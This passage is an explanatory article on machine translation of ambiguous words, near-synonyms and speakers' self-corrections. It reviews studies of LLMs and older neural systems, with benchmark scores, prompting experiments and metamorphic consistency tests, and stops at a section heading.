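Most LLMs process text from left to right. When an LLM reads "He bought a bass and cooked it", the vector it builds for "bass" cannot reflect "cooked", which comes later. Only the vectors for "cooked" and the words after it can include that clue, and the model can use all of these vectors once it begins to translate.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through the layers of three models, ranging from 117 million parameters to 32 billion (Qwen2.5). They used pairs of sentences in which one word has different senses, such as the *mouse* that a cat chases and the *mouse* that needs new batteries. In all three models, the two vectors for the word were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer again in the late ones, but the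 models' predictions of the next word differed most at the very end.

To find out which layers controlled the predictions, the researchers took the word's vector from one sentence and inserted it into the other at the same layer. In Qwen2.5, about 24% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence the vector came from when the swap was in the early layers, compared with 95% when it was in the late layers. The late layers therefore still distinguished the two senses, even though the distance between the vectors no longer showed it.

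Scott and colleagues kept only sentence pairs for which a model's predictions clearly differed, so their experiment shows what happens when a model separates two senses, not how often it fails to. The experiment also involved no translation. When they switched off one layer at a time, they found no common location for this separation across models. Removing almost any layer of a Llama model destroyed the difference between its predictions, whereas removing a late layer of Qwen2.5 had little effect.

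Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, created ambiguous words by merging pairs of unrelated words from collections of recipes and children's stories, so that "marmelade" and "structure" both became "structalade". They then trained small language models from scratch on the altered texts. The models learned to tell the two meanings apart internally. When the original words remained in the text alongside the invented one, as synonyms do in real languages, overall accuracy did not change significantly, but the models became worse at generating the ambiguous words and their synonyms. A model can therefore identify the right meaning and still be worse at choosing which word to write, because several words now fit the same place.

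Among language models that don't translate, those trained on several languages also distinguish a word's meanings less well. Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, compared 20 models trained on English or Spanish alone with four multilingual ones. People had rated how closely related a word's meanings were in sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". The researchers measured how well the distances between a model's vectors predicted these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. After accounting for model size and layer, multilingual models scored an estimated 0.16 lower.

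Three measurable differences statistically accounted for the whole penalty: the multilingual models' vectors were more bunched together, their tokenisers split words into more pieces, and, in Spanish, they gave less attention to the word that settles the meaning. Unexpectedly, models that gave more attention to that word did worse overall. The study is correlational, and its models are small and far from the state of the art, so it does not establish that today's largest LLMs have the same penalty.

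### Matching examples and extra training

If a model favors a word's common meaning despite the context, one remedy is to give it examples of the rare sense just before it translates. *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Iyer, Chen and Birch, 2023) tested this on LLMs that are now several generations old. A separate program identified the sense of the most ambiguous word in the sentence. The researchers then searched 1.8 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament's proceedings for others that used the word in that sense, and added up to five of them to the prompt with their translations.

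In translation into Spanish and Italian, the three largest models were 1.3 to 4.0 points more accurate on DiBiMT with five selected examples than with five random ones. BLOOMZ, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 68.6% to 71.3% in Spanish, where DeepL scored 63.9% at the time. The smallest model, Llama with 7 billion parameters, improved in Italian but got worse in Spanish.

The gains are modest, and the separate program did the hardest part, which was identifying the sense. The examples then more or less showed the model which word to use. If the program had identified the wrong sense, the examples would presumably have pushed the model towards the wrong word.

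Iyer and colleagues also changed the balance of sense frequencies by fine-tuning three models of about 7 billion parameters on up to 100,000 sentence pairs. Half of the pairs contained words with very many senses, and the other half contained very rare senses. Alpaca, whose earlier instruction training had been only in English, improved from 49.8% to 63.3% in Spanish and from 45.2% to 59.6% in Italian. BLOOMZ, already a capable translator, did not improve when the researchers selected the final version by its general training score. It gained a little only when they selected the version that did best on DiBiMT, the same benchmark used to test it.

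That pattern suggests that much of Alpaca's gain came from learning to translate at all. Its general translation scores also rose. Fine-tuning can also erode an LLM's other strengths, as Stap found. By Bayes' rule, a model trained on many rare senses should become more likely to choose a rare sense where the writer meant the common one. DiBiMT would barely measure this error, because few of its sentences use a word in its most common sense.

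### Naming the subject of the text

A sense that is rare in general may be common in a particular field. If the rare sense in the opening example made up 40% of the word's uses in legal texts, the same context, which favors that sense tenfold, would give it a probability of 87% instead of 34%. Telling a model what a text is about should therefore help, if the model has learned how words are used in that field.

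Man and colleagues tested this for English-to-Chinese translation in five fields: education, law, news, science and spoken language. In a law, for example, "system" usually means a framework (*tixi*) rather than a technical system (*xitong*). They marked the ambiguous words in the test sentences and counted how many the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 translated with the meaning that fits the field.

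| Prompt | Ambiguous words correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain request to translate | 41.5 |
| Plain request, with the field named | 44.6 |
| Plain request, with a field label for every word | 39.1 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 45.6 |
| Step by step, with the field named | 46.5 |
| Step by step, with the model guessing the field | 36.7 |
| Five example translations | 42.1 |
| Five examples, each with its field named | 38.5 |
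| Translate, then review | 43.4 |
| Translate, then review with the field named | 44.2 |

Naming the field once raised accuracy by three points overall and by seven in science, but adding field names to the examples lowered the score. Labelling every word also lowered it, apparently because the model then translated word by word.

Asking the model to work out the field for itself gave the worst result, lowering the score by nine points overall and 15 in science. A wrong guess acts as false context that biases every later choice, and nothing in the prompt contradicts it. A person who knows the field should therefore state it.

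These percentages are low partly because the task is hard for a small model. The researchers' lists of correct words may also lack some good synonyms, as the first version of DiBiMT's lists did. Differences of a point or less between prompts in the table are weak evidence that one prompt is better than another.

### Sentences from the surrounding document

Each independent clue multiplies the context factor. If the sentence itself favours the rare sense tenfold and the sentence before it favours it fivefold, the combined factor is 50, and the second clue raises the probability of the rare sense from 34% to 72%. Clues from the same paragraph are rarely fully independent, so the real gain is smaller, but a system that translates each sentence separately loses the evidence from the other sentences.

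Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, tested how well 12 LLMs use a preceding sentence. Each test item is a pair of English sentences with a French translation of the first. In one part of the test, the model chooses between two French translations of the second sentence. For example, in "And then the attack took place. A truly terrible attack.", if the first sentence is translated with *attaque*, the second should also use *attaque* rather than *assaut*.

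On these word-choice items, where guessing would score 50%, NLLB-200, which is not an LLM, chose correctly 61% of the time. Earlier NMT systems built to use context scored between 52% and 57%. GPT-4o scored 94% on the half of the items reserved for final testing, with a plain prompt and no instructions on how to reason.

The result shows that LLMs of that generation could use a preceding sentence far better than older systems. It is weaker evidence about ambiguous words, because "attack" has the same sense in both sentences and the test rewards consistent wording. The model also received the French translation of the first sentence, which already contained the right word. The first paragraph of a new document has no such translation, so a model that keeps its wording consistent may repeat an early mistake in later paragraphs.

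### Step-by-step reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting means telling a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Ataee and colleagues told models to find the difficult word, look for the matching text in the earlier sentence and then decide. On the held-back items, this raised GPT-4o's score from 94% to 96% and the open model Phi-4's from 89% to 92%. GPT-4's score fell from 94% to 91%, and the score of the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which already reasons before every answer, fell from 86% to 78%.

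When the models had to write the second sentence themselves, reasoning hardly changed its quality. On COMET, a learned score that runs roughly from 0 to 1, GPT-4 gained 0.007 on the word-choice items and GPT-4o lost 0.005, while most of the weaker models got worse with reasoning.

The researchers describe a "wise get wiser" effect, in which reasoning helps the models that were already best. The evidence for this is fairly good for pronouns. Across the 12 models, the correlation between a model's starting score and its gain was between 0.59 and 0.81, depending on the measure. For word choice it was between 0.21 and 0.52, and with only 12 models, a correlation below about 0.58 is compatible with no effect.

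*WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning about senses more directly, without any translation. It asked six open LLMs whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Writing out the reasoning raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 78.5% where the meanings were clearly distinct, but accuracy fell from 67.7% to 66.8% where the differences were subtle. Models that reasoned at length tended to treat small differences in context as differences in meaning. One decided that *club* had two meanings because one sentence was about a social club and the other about a club's decision-making body.

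Giving the models a list of the word's possible senses helped more, raising accuracy by about six points for clear distinctions and by more than four for subtle ones, with or without reasoning. For clear distinctions, using both the list and reasoning worked best, at 84.9%. When the models only had to choose the right sense from the list for a single sentence, reasoning raised accuracy from 86.3% to 92.7%. Reasoning seems to work best when the model is given the meanings to choose between.

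### What works with the models of 2026

The experiments on prompts used models that are now old, many with fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the gains won't be the same size in newer models. But in Wu and colleagues' experiment, familiar meanings still held back models as recent as GPT-5.5.

Pass rates on the Last Translation Benchmark rose steeply once the prompt included the contributors' rules, and this is the best evidence about remedies for current systems. Same-sense examples helped BLOOMZ, and a list of senses helped the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, but the contributors' rules helped strong models much more. Stating the meaning of a troublesome word ("*shot* here means a small drink") is therefore the best-supported remedy, but someone must first notice that the word is troublesome.

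A user who hasn't noticed an ambiguous word can still name the subject of the text and include the surrounding paragraphs. This takes little effort and should help, though these experiments can't predict how much it would help a 2026 model. The case for asking the model to reason step by step is weaker. It helped some strong models a little, harmed several weak ones, and did the most harm when a small model had to guess a missing fact. Neither kind of prompt can settle the meaning of "He bought a bass" if nothing else in the text or the request indicates whether he bought a fish or an instrument, so the system would have to ask the user.

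## What goes wrong with words that look interchangeable?

Near-synonyms cause trouble in both the target and the source language. The target language may have several words for one meaning, only some of which fit the sentence, and a system may pick one that doesn't. Researchers call choosing among these words *lexical selection*. In the source text, replacing "doughnut" with "donut" doesn't change the meaning, but the system may still translate the sentence differently. Researchers measure *consistency*, the share of such changes that leave the translation as it was. Tests of lexical selection include LLMs, whereas most of the evidence on consistency comes from NMT systems of 2019 to 2023.

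### Why synonymy depends on the sentence

The usual test for whether two words are synonyms is to swap them. Hauer and Kondrak (2020), in *Synonymy = Translational Equivalence*, count two words as synonymous if either can replace the other in a sentence without changing its meaning. Absolute synonyms pass this test in every context, and near-synonyms only in some. Two words may each be interchangeable with a third but not with each other. "Accusation" can replace "charge" in a courtroom, and "charge" can replace "cost" on a bill, but "accusation" cannot replace "cost".

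Hauer and Kondrak also prove that near-synonyms always share a translation. Because "gist" and "essence" are near-synonyms, at least one pair of sentences means the same and differs only in these words, such as "We understand the gist of the argument" and "We understand the essence of the argument". A single Spanish sentence can therefore translate both, for instance *Entendemos la esencia del argumento*. Whatever corresponds to "gist" in that sentence also corresponds to "essence", so here the shared translation is *esencia*.

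The theorem covers only contexts in which the two words are interchangeable, which excludes phrases such as "vanilla essence", where "gist" cannot replace "essence". It also does not make the shared translation the only correct one. *Entendemos lo esencial del argumento* would do just as well, and a system could use one version for "gist" and the other for "essence" without making a mistake. The test also ignores differences of register and style, which a translator has to consider.

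Edmonds's *Translating near-synonyms* lists "provide", "supply", "furnish", "offer", "volunteer", "afford" and "bring" as possible English translations of the French verb *fournir*. "Provide" may suggest foresight, "supply" may suggest making up what is lacking, and "volunteer" implies free choice. It may be that none of them matches the meaning of *fournir* in a given text, so a translator often has to lose or add a nuance.

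Edmonds compared the English and French versions of a text about a bank and found several kinds of mismatch. French *amorcer* means to begin something that prepares for something else, and English has no verb for that. *Commencer* is an ordinary French word, but its English relative "commence" is formal. "Poor" can sound disparaging, but *démunis* probably does not. The English text uses "institution" for both non-profit organisations and regulated, profit-making ones, but the French text apparently has to use *association* for the non-profit ones and *établissement* or *banque* for the others. A translator who treats these French words as interchangeable can tell the reader something false about the organisation.

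Edmonds wrote about an older kind of system, which translated through an explicit, language-neutral representation of meaning. He argued that it should treat nuances as preferences, not requirements, because writers often only hint at them. The best word then satisfies the most preferences about nuance, style, grammar and which words usually go together. A neural system has no list of these preferences. It gives each candidate word one probability that mixes them all with how common the word is, so a common word that is roughly right can presumably score higher than a rarer one with the right nuance.

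Dictionary synonyms often fail in a real sentence. Annotators for DiBiMT, the test of ambiguous words, rejected 59.6% of the words that BabelNet gave for the correct sense. Martelli and colleagues report rejection rates of 21.8% for Spanish, 44.4% for German, 47.1% for Italian, 49.8% for Russian, 62.9% for Chinese, 64.5% for Dutch, 91.3% for Bulgarian and 95.3% for Slovene.

Martelli and colleagues conclude that synonyms are not interchangeable in translation and that the dictionary contains errors. The Bulgarian and Slovene figures must mostly reflect errors, since no language's synonyms could differ that much from one another. Without those two languages, the average falls to 48%. That figure still includes both words that are wrong everywhere and words that are wrong only in the given sentence, so the effect of context alone is smaller by an unknown amount. Still, a system that identified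 the right sense and then used any word from the dictionary entry would often have chosen a bad translation.

### One English word, several target words

Farsi has several words for the date fruit, depending on how ripe and dry it is. *Khorma* is ripe and dried, *rotab* is fresh and soft, and *kharak* is unripe and half dried. "She brings me dried dates and tells me old stories" therefore requires *khorma*. *Using Language Models to Disambiguate Lexical Choices in Translation* (Barua, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) presents a test made of 1,377 sentence pairs like this one, from English into nine languages.

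To find suitable words, they matched English words with their translations in large collections of subtitles, talks and other translated text. They kept English words that had at least two translations occurring at least 50 times each. They then removed translations that came from a different sense of the word, as with Spanish *avión* (aircraft) and *plano* (flat surface) for "plane", so that the remaining translations of each word shared one sense.

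They also required the translations to be used about equally often. If a word had two translations, each had to account for about 46% to 54% of uses. So always choosing the more common one, which works well for ambiguous words in ordinary text, helps little here.

Three native speakers of each language then saw only the English sentence and the candidate words, and chose a word. Barua and colleagues kept a sentence if most speakers chose the word in the original translation. The table shows how often that happened, which kind of system did best, and how accurate GPT-4's written rules of usage were.

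| Target language | Sentences in which most speakers chose the original word (%) | Most accurate without written rules | GPT-4's rules that speakers judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 81.3 | GPT-4 | 100.0 |
| Afrikaans | 78.9 | GPT-4 and NMT about equal | 99.2 |
| Japanese | 76.0 | GPT-4 | 99.1 |
| Galician | 67.0 | GPT-4 and NMT about equal | 99.4 |
| Tamil | 65.3 | GPT-4 and NMT about equal | 99.2 |
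| Armenian | 63.9 | GPT-4 | 86.2 |
| Telugu | 63.3 | NMT | 98.0 |
| Hindi | 61.0 | NMT | 98.5 |
| Farsi | 59.0 | GPT-4 and NMT about equal | 95.1 |

In just under a third of the sentences, on average, the speakers did not settle on the original word. In some of these, the English probably lacked the necessary information, as with older and younger brothers in Mandarin. In others, either word may have been acceptable. Leaving these sentences out was reasonable, since a system cannot be expected to do better on them than people.

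On the sentences that remained, GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) chose the right word 67% to 85% of the time, depending on the language. It beat the two NMT systems, NLLB-200 and Google's MADLAD-400, by 4 to 15 points in Armenian, Japanese and Latvian. The two smaller open LLMs did much worse. Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) beat Gemma 1.1 (7 billion) in all nine languages, but in seven of them both did worse than a program that always gave the word most common in the test set.

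The comparison favours the LLMs in one respect. They saw the list of candidate words and had to choose one, after explaining their reasoning. The NMT systems translated the whole sentence freely, and a program then searched the result for a word on the list. If it found none, it recorded an error, even if the system had used a good word that the list lacked. The speakers judged the lists complete for only 72% to 92% of the English words, depending on the language. The real gap between GPT-4 and the NMT systems may therefore be smaller than the gap in their scores.

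### Written rules of usage

A bilingual dictionary often explains when to use each translation. Barua and colleagues had the LLMs write such explanations. For each English word, they gave the model up to 50 example sentences per translation and asked how the translations differ. For "art", one rule is that Japanese *bijutsu* refers to fine and visual arts, such as painting and sculpture, while *geijutsu* also includes music, literature and performance. Native speakers found GPT-4's rules almost entirely correct, except those for Armenian.

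Adding a model's own rules to the prompt improved its accuracy in nearly every language, and the weaker models gained most. Although the model already had the knowledge that went into the rules, it had example sentences to work from when it wrote them, and a written rule states the relevant distinction when the model has to choose. GPT-4's rules raised the accuracy of the small open models by as much as 23%, and in several languages these models came close to GPT-4 or passed it.

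The result agrees with the experiments on ambiguous words, where a list of senses helped models choose the intended one. It is also useful in practice, because a strong model needs to write the rules only once and a cheaper model can then apply them.

Even with the rules, the models remained well below native speakers. Part of that gap comes from the test's design, because it includes only sentences on which most speakers had already agreed with the translator. Barua and colleagues suspect that the rules are accurate but miss some features of context that can affect word choice. The models date from 2024, and the test covers at most about 20 English words per language, so the percentages do not describe current systems or ordinary text.

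### When a synonym in the source changes the translation

For a set of sentence pairs that differ only in a synonym, consistency has a simple definition:

consistency = pairs with identical translations ÷ all pairs

Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021), in *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, used synonyms to test NMT systems that they had trained to translate English into Dutch. They needed synonyms with no difference in nuance, so they took them from British and American spelling and vocabulary. Their 20 pairs include "doughnut" and "donut", "aubergine" and "eggplant", "tumour" and "tumor", and "football" and "soccer". Both words in each pair translate to the same Dutch word.

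The researchers inserted the synonyms into simple made-up sentences, such as "The poet criticises the king that eats the doughnut", and into longer ones assembled from real phrases, and swapped them in natural sentences. They trained systems on one million, about nine million and all 69 million sentence pairs, five times for each amount. The table gives the average consistency for the whole sentence and for the translation of the synonym alone.

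| Test sentences | What had to stay the same | 1 million pairs (%) | About 9 million pairs (%) | 69 million pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up | Whole sentence | 49 | 67 | 76 |
| Made-up | Synonym only | 67 | 82 | 93 |
| Assembled | Whole sentence | 34 | 55 | 62 |
| Assembled | Synonym only | 62 | 84 | 93 |
| Natural | Whole sentence | 37 | 52 | 63 |
| Natural | Synonym only | 61 | 75 | 85 |

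Even the system with the most training text changed its translation of more than a third of the natural sentences when the only difference was whether one word was British or American. In many of these cases, it translated the synonym the same way both times but changed other parts of the sentence. For "tumour" and "tumor", the Dutch word stayed the same in 87% of natural sentences, on average across the three training sizes, but the whole translation stayed the same in only 50%.

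This happens because each token influences the vectors of all the others. "Doughnut" and "donut" are different tokens, or different sequences of tokens, so swapping one for the other slightly shifts every vector in the sentence. When two Dutch wordings are almost equally probable, a slight shift is enough to change which one the system outputs.

Rare words caused the most trouble. In natural sentences, consistency was 9% for "flautist" and "flutist", which each occur little more than a hundred times in the 69 million sentence pairs. It was 17% for "ladybird" and "ladybug", and 75% for "moustache" and "mustache". Rarity does not explain everything, since "shopping trolley" occurs only 217 times and its consistency was still 70%.

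Changing a word in an unrelated sentence can also alter a translation. Dankers and colleagues joined two unrelated sentences with "and", changed one noun in the first, and checked whether the translation of the second changed. With the most training text and natural sentences, it stayed the same 72% of the time. When they replaced the whole first sentence, that fell to 47%.

In a manual check of 900 pairs of translations that differed after the source was changed, most differences were errors or rephrasings. When the change did not involve synonyms, 40% of the differences were errors in one of the two translations, 38% were rephrasings, 16% reflected a real ambiguity in the English and 6% were formatting differences. The differences after a synonym swap were mostly of the same kinds, and only 24% involved the synonym itself. In those cases, the most common fault was that the system left one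 of the two words untranslated. Systems trained on less text made more errors and rephrased less often.

Dankers and colleagues looked for reasons that might justify a rephrasing, such as a difference in tone between the British and American words, and found none.

### Variation that only one language can express

Most synonyms, unlike British and American spellings, differ in nuance. Japanese speakers can change the politeness of the verb, choose a masculine word for "me" or suggest that the action was a favour, and "She returned the book to me" is still a reasonable English translation. Bremerman, Ren and May (2022), in *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation*, define *natural asemantic variation* as a change of wording in the source language that would not affect the translation into a particular target language. French can stress the subject of a sentence in a way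 that written English cannot easily reproduce, so the stressed and unstressed versions count as variants for translation into English, but not into a language that can express the stress.

Bremerman and colleagues took their sentences from the language-learning company Duolingo, which had collected an average of 300 accepted translations for each English sentence. They reversed the direction, so that hundreds of Portuguese or Japanese sentences all had the same English translation. To score a system, they grouped its identical outputs and ranked the groups by size:

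consistency = (g₁ ÷ 1 + g₂ ÷ 2 + g₃ ÷ 3 + …) ÷ n

where g₁ is the size of the largest group, g₂ the size of the next largest, and n the number of source sentences. Suppose 1,000 variants produce one English sentence 750 times, another 200 times and a third 50 times. The score is (750 + 100 + 16.7) ÷ 1,000, or about 87%. A system that gave the same translation every time would score 100%.

M2M-100, an open NMT system for 100 languages, scored between 52% and 56% when translating from Hungarian, Japanese and Portuguese. Some of its failures were serious. It correctly translated *por favor, não a desperte agora* as "Please don't wake her up now", but when the sentence began with *por obséquio*, a rarer way to say "please", it produced "For obsession, don't wake her up now". It had apparently not learned the rarer phrase and used an English word that looks like it.

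Further training on such variants helped a good deal. The table gives BLEU and consistency, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source language | M2M-100 as released: BLEU / consistency | After training on ten variants per sentence | After training on all variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 49.3 / 55.8 | 65.9 / 75.7 | 65.5 / 78.8 |
| Japanese | 44.6 / 52.4 | 65.2 / 73.8 | 55.3 / 75.2 |
| Portuguese | 49.5 / 54.7 | 67.3 / 72.3 | 66.7 / 77.6 |

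Translation from Korean and Vietnamese also improved, although the researchers had used no variants from those languages in training. For Korean, consistency rose from 58.5% to 73.2%. Training on only the most frequent version of each sentence also raised BLEU, so some of the gain in that score comes from training on Duolingo's short, plain sentences. But that training made Portuguese translations less consistent, at 47.3%. The improved systems also lost some quality on other kinds of text.

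The Japanese row shows that translations can become more consistent while getting worse. Training on every variant raised consistency slightly but cut BLEU by ten points. Although BLEU penalizes correct synonyms, a drop that large is unlikely to come from word choice alone.

### Tests that swap one word

Checking a translation normally requires someone who knows both languages. Software engineers avoid this with *metamorphic testing*, in which a program changes the input in a known way and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. *Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applies this method with a program called TransRepair, which swaps one word for another that tends to appear in the same contexts and compares the rest of the two translations. The words need not be synonyms, so "girls" could replace "boys".

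In July 2019, Google Translate translated "good" into Chinese as *hen hao de* (very good) in "Men do good research in computer science" but as *henduo* (a lot of) in "Women do good research in computer science." Someone who saw only one of the translations would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

TransRepair generated 21,960 altered sentences by swapping words in 2,001 sentences of news commentary, then threw out 17,268 because the swap had disturbed the grammar. The researchers checked 400 of the remaining sentences by hand and found three invalid ones. One was invalid because the program had replaced the ambiguous word "kind" with "sort" in "He was a kind spirit with a big heart".

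They then compared 298 pairs of translations by eye, looking for any difference beyond the swapped word in meaning, tone or the characters used for a name. Google Translate was inconsistent in 36% of them, and a system the researchers had trained themselves was inconsistent in 47%. The automatic comparison found 85% of the inconsistencies that people had found in Google Translate's output, and 81% of its warnings about that output were correct. It wrongly flagged a pair in which one translation had *shang wei* and the other *hai mei you*, which both mean "not yet", and it missed an added *er* ("but"), a single character that changes the tone of a sentence.

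Later tools had the same weakness. *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (Xie, Jin and colleagues, 2023) examined five of them on Google Translate's English-to-Chinese service. Harmless synonyms in the output explained 72.5% of the false alarms from a tool called CAT and 88.2% of those from Purity. Purity translates a noun phrase on its own and checks that the same words appear in the translation of the full sentence. It flagged a translation of "English tests and Chinese tests for the children" as wrong because "tests" was *kaoshi* in one version and *ceshi* in the other, although both are correct.

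A third tool, PatInv, uses the opposite relation, in which sentences with different meanings must have different translations. In its test sentence, most policies would cover a building's maintenance costs in January "during the pandemic", and PatInv changed "pandemic" to "holiday". Microsoft's Bing translated "policies" as *baodan* (insurance policies) in the original sentence and as *zhengce* (government policies) in the altered one. Because the two translations differed, PatInv reported no error. Changing "pandemic" had altered the sense the system gave to an ambiguous word elsewhere in the sentence, much as "large" caused a car boot to be translated as footwear in the experiments on misleading neighbours.

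### How far this applies to LLMs

All these measurements are of NMT systems, most of them now several generations old. No one seems to have published a repeat of the Dutch or Duolingo experiments with an LLM as the translator. The nearest large study is *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which describes about 560,000 metamorphic tests of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 on language tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering. It identifies the same problem the translation tools had, which is that two outputs can differ and both be acceptable. A program then has to check whether they mean the same thing, and its errors affect the test results.

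Larger and better-trained models would probably translate a sentence more consistently when a synonym replaces one of its words, since consistency rose with the amount of training text in the Dutch test. But LLMs often choose tokens partly at random, so they can translate the same sentence in two different ways. A consistency test of an LLM would have to measure that variation first and subtract it.

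### A harmless change and a harmful one

A consistency score can detect that a translation changed, but not whether the change is an error, as two examples from Dankers and colleagues show. In one, a system switched between *atleet* (athlete) and *sporter* (sportsman) because of an unrelated word some distance away. In the other, it sometimes translated "doughnut" in "The child admires the king that eats the doughnut" as *ezel* (donkey).

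Suppose a system correctly translates "The athlete eats the doughnut" into Dutch as *De atleet eet de donut*. Someone then changes "doughnut" to "donut", and the system produces one of the translations below.

| New translation | Identical to the first? | Words shared in order | Score after TransRepair removes the differing word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *De sporter eet de donut* | No | 4 of 5 | 1.0 | Practically unchanged |
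| *De atleet eet de ezel* | No | 4 of 5 | 1.0 | The athlete eats a donkey |

Every measure gives both translations the same score, because it measures how much of the wording changed, and both changed by one word. A test that demands identical output rejects both, as does one that requires more than 80% of the words to match. TransRepair would accept both, because it expects the translation of the swapped word to change and so deletes a differing stretch from each translation before comparing them.

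Telling synonyms from mistranslations requires comparing meanings. Xie and colleagues match each word in one translation to its counterpart in the other and compare their meanings, which would accept *atleet* and *sporter* but flag *donut* and *ezel*. This improved a combined score for avoiding false alarms and catching errors by an average of 29.9% over the five older tools.

Comparing the meanings of two translations cannot settle some fine differences. Dankers and colleagues give the example of "the single largest business establishment", which one translation rendered as *de grootste* (the largest) and another as *de enige grootste* (the only largest). Whether that is a rephrasing or a mistake depends on the text. The comparison also does not show which of two conflicting translations is wrong, and it misses any mistake that both contain. If Bing had written *zhengce* for "policies" both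 times, the comparison would not have shown that the word refers to the wrong kind of policy.

Making translations more consistent often doesn't make them more correct. When TransRepair found an inconsistent pair of translations, it took the version that agreed best with the translations of other altered sentences and adapted it to fit the original sentence. Human reviewers judged that this improved consistency in 87% of the pairs it changed, but made the translations more acceptable in only 27% of cases and worse in 8%.

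## What happens to a translation when the speaker corrects himself or herself?

A self-repair leaves a system with two words of which the speaker means only one, whereas a near-synonym leaves it with several that could all be right. Suppose a pharmacist tells a customer to "take two, no, three tablets". "Two" is the withdrawn word, or reparandum; "no" is the editing phrase, or interregnum; and "three" is the repair. The word "tablets" belongs to the sentence either way. To get the dose, a listener has to replace "two" with "three" and treat "no" as a comment on the sentence, not as part of it.

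People often correct themselves when they speak. Spilker, Klarner and Görz report in *Processing Self Corrections in a speech to speech system* that nearly 21% of the turns in a collection of conversations about appointments and travel plans contain at least one self-correction.

If the speech recogniser leaves out punctuation, the pharmacist's sentence reaches the translator as "take two no three tablets". English readers can probably work it out, since "no three tablets" isn't natural English. A Spanish translation is easier to misread, because *no* means both "no" and "not". The table shows five sentences a system could plausibly produce.

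| Spanish output | What happened to the repair | What the customer understands |
|---|---|---|
| *Tome dos o tres comprimidos* | Both numbers kept as if both were meant | Take two or three tablets |
| *Tome dos comprimidos* | Withdrawn number kept | Take two tablets |
| *Tome tres comprimidos* | Correction kept alone | Take three tablets |
| *Tome dos, no, tres comprimidos* | Whole repair reproduced | Take two, no, three tablets |
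| *Tome dos, no tres comprimidos* | Whole repair reproduced, one comma lost | Take two, not three tablets |

*Tome dos comprimidos* is probably the most dangerous, because it reads naturally and gives the customer no reason to doubt it. *Dos o tres* turns a correction into a choice. The last version reverses the instruction, although it differs from a correct translation by only a comma.

Only two of the five give the right dose. One keeps only the correction, as human interpreters usually do, according to *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's example, "The meeting is on Wednes- uh, Thursday" becomes "The meeting is on Thursday". The other reproduces the whole repair, which is just as accurate but leaves the reader to make the correction. Which is better depends on what the translation is for.

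Leaving out the withdrawn words can also lose information. Spilker and colleagues point out that a later part of the sentence may refer back to those words. If a translation of "Give Maria, no, her brother three tablets" leaves out "Maria", the reader can't tell whose brother is meant.

### Why withdrawn words are hard to recognise

Writers delete their mistakes before anyone reads them, so the text that translation systems learn from contains few withdrawn words. It does contain many ordinary uses of the phrases that introduce a correction, as in "there are no tablets left" or "you know what I mean". In effect, "no" is ambiguous, and "ignore what I just said" is one of the rare senses that systems tend to miss. Even in conversation, these phrases don't reliably signal a correction. For example, one telephone speaker begins "I mean, you know, you can't tell it" without correcting anything.

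Many repairs have no editing phrase. *SPACER* (Upadhye, Li and Futrell, 2025) collects 576 cases of a speaker replacing one word with another in Switchboard, a set of American telephone conversations. One speaker said that something "might be talking referring to" an alternative to the military draft. Another said "the Soviet military of the Soviet government", meaning only the government. That phrase is grammatical, so a system could translate it as the armed forces of that government.

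Withdrawn words usually fit their sentences too. The researchers cut off each correction, leaving only the word the speaker had taken back, and asked English speakers to replace any word that seemed wrong. In 1,731 of 3,168 responses (55%), people changed nothing. One speaker had changed "standing" to "sitting" in a remark about people standing around wondering what to do, and "standing" also makes sense there. People found the mistake in less than 45% of responses, because some changed a different word. In a sentence where the speaker had corrected "east coast" to "northeast coast", one participant kept "east coast" and changed "fish store" to "tourist store". People also changed a word in 22% of responses to sentences the speaker had never corrected.

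A translation system has an advantage over these participants, because its input normally contains the replacement as well. The two words tend to be alike, and Spilker and colleagues built a filter on that likeness for Verbmobil, a German speech translation project. It borrowed the mathematics of machine translation by treating the withdrawn word *w* as a "translation" of its replacement *r*:

P(w | r) = α × P(word w | word r) + β × P(meaning class of w | meaning class of r) + γ × P(part of speech of w | part of speech of r)

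The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. The training data contained only 3,200 repairs, so most pairs of words never appeared in it and the filter relied heavily on meaning class and part of speech. These make "Thursday" a more likely counterpart of "Friday" than "eating" is, even if neither pair occurs in the training data.

When the sound of the speech suggested a break, the filter compared up to four words before it with up to four words after it, a window wide enough for 98% of repairs. On German test conversations, the filter found 49% of the repairs, and 70% of those it reported were real. It would have found 71% if it could also detect every word the speaker had broken off halfway, such as "Wednes-". The filter is more than 20 years old, but it illustrates two difficulties. It worked best with evidence that transcripts often lack, and likeness alone cannot separate a correction from a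 list. In "take two, three tablets", "two" and "three" are as alike as they would be in a correction, but many people would say this to mean two or three.

Modern LLMs do better when told what to look for. In *Z-Scores*, Teleki, Janjur and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a simple instruction to remove the disfluencies from Switchboard transcripts. It removed 85% of the withdrawn words, although about a quarter of everything it removed should have stayed. A request to translate normally contains no such instruction. LLMs also translated ambiguous words far better when the prompt included a rule pointing out the difficulty, and the same may be true of withdrawn words.

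### Which disfluencies lower translation quality

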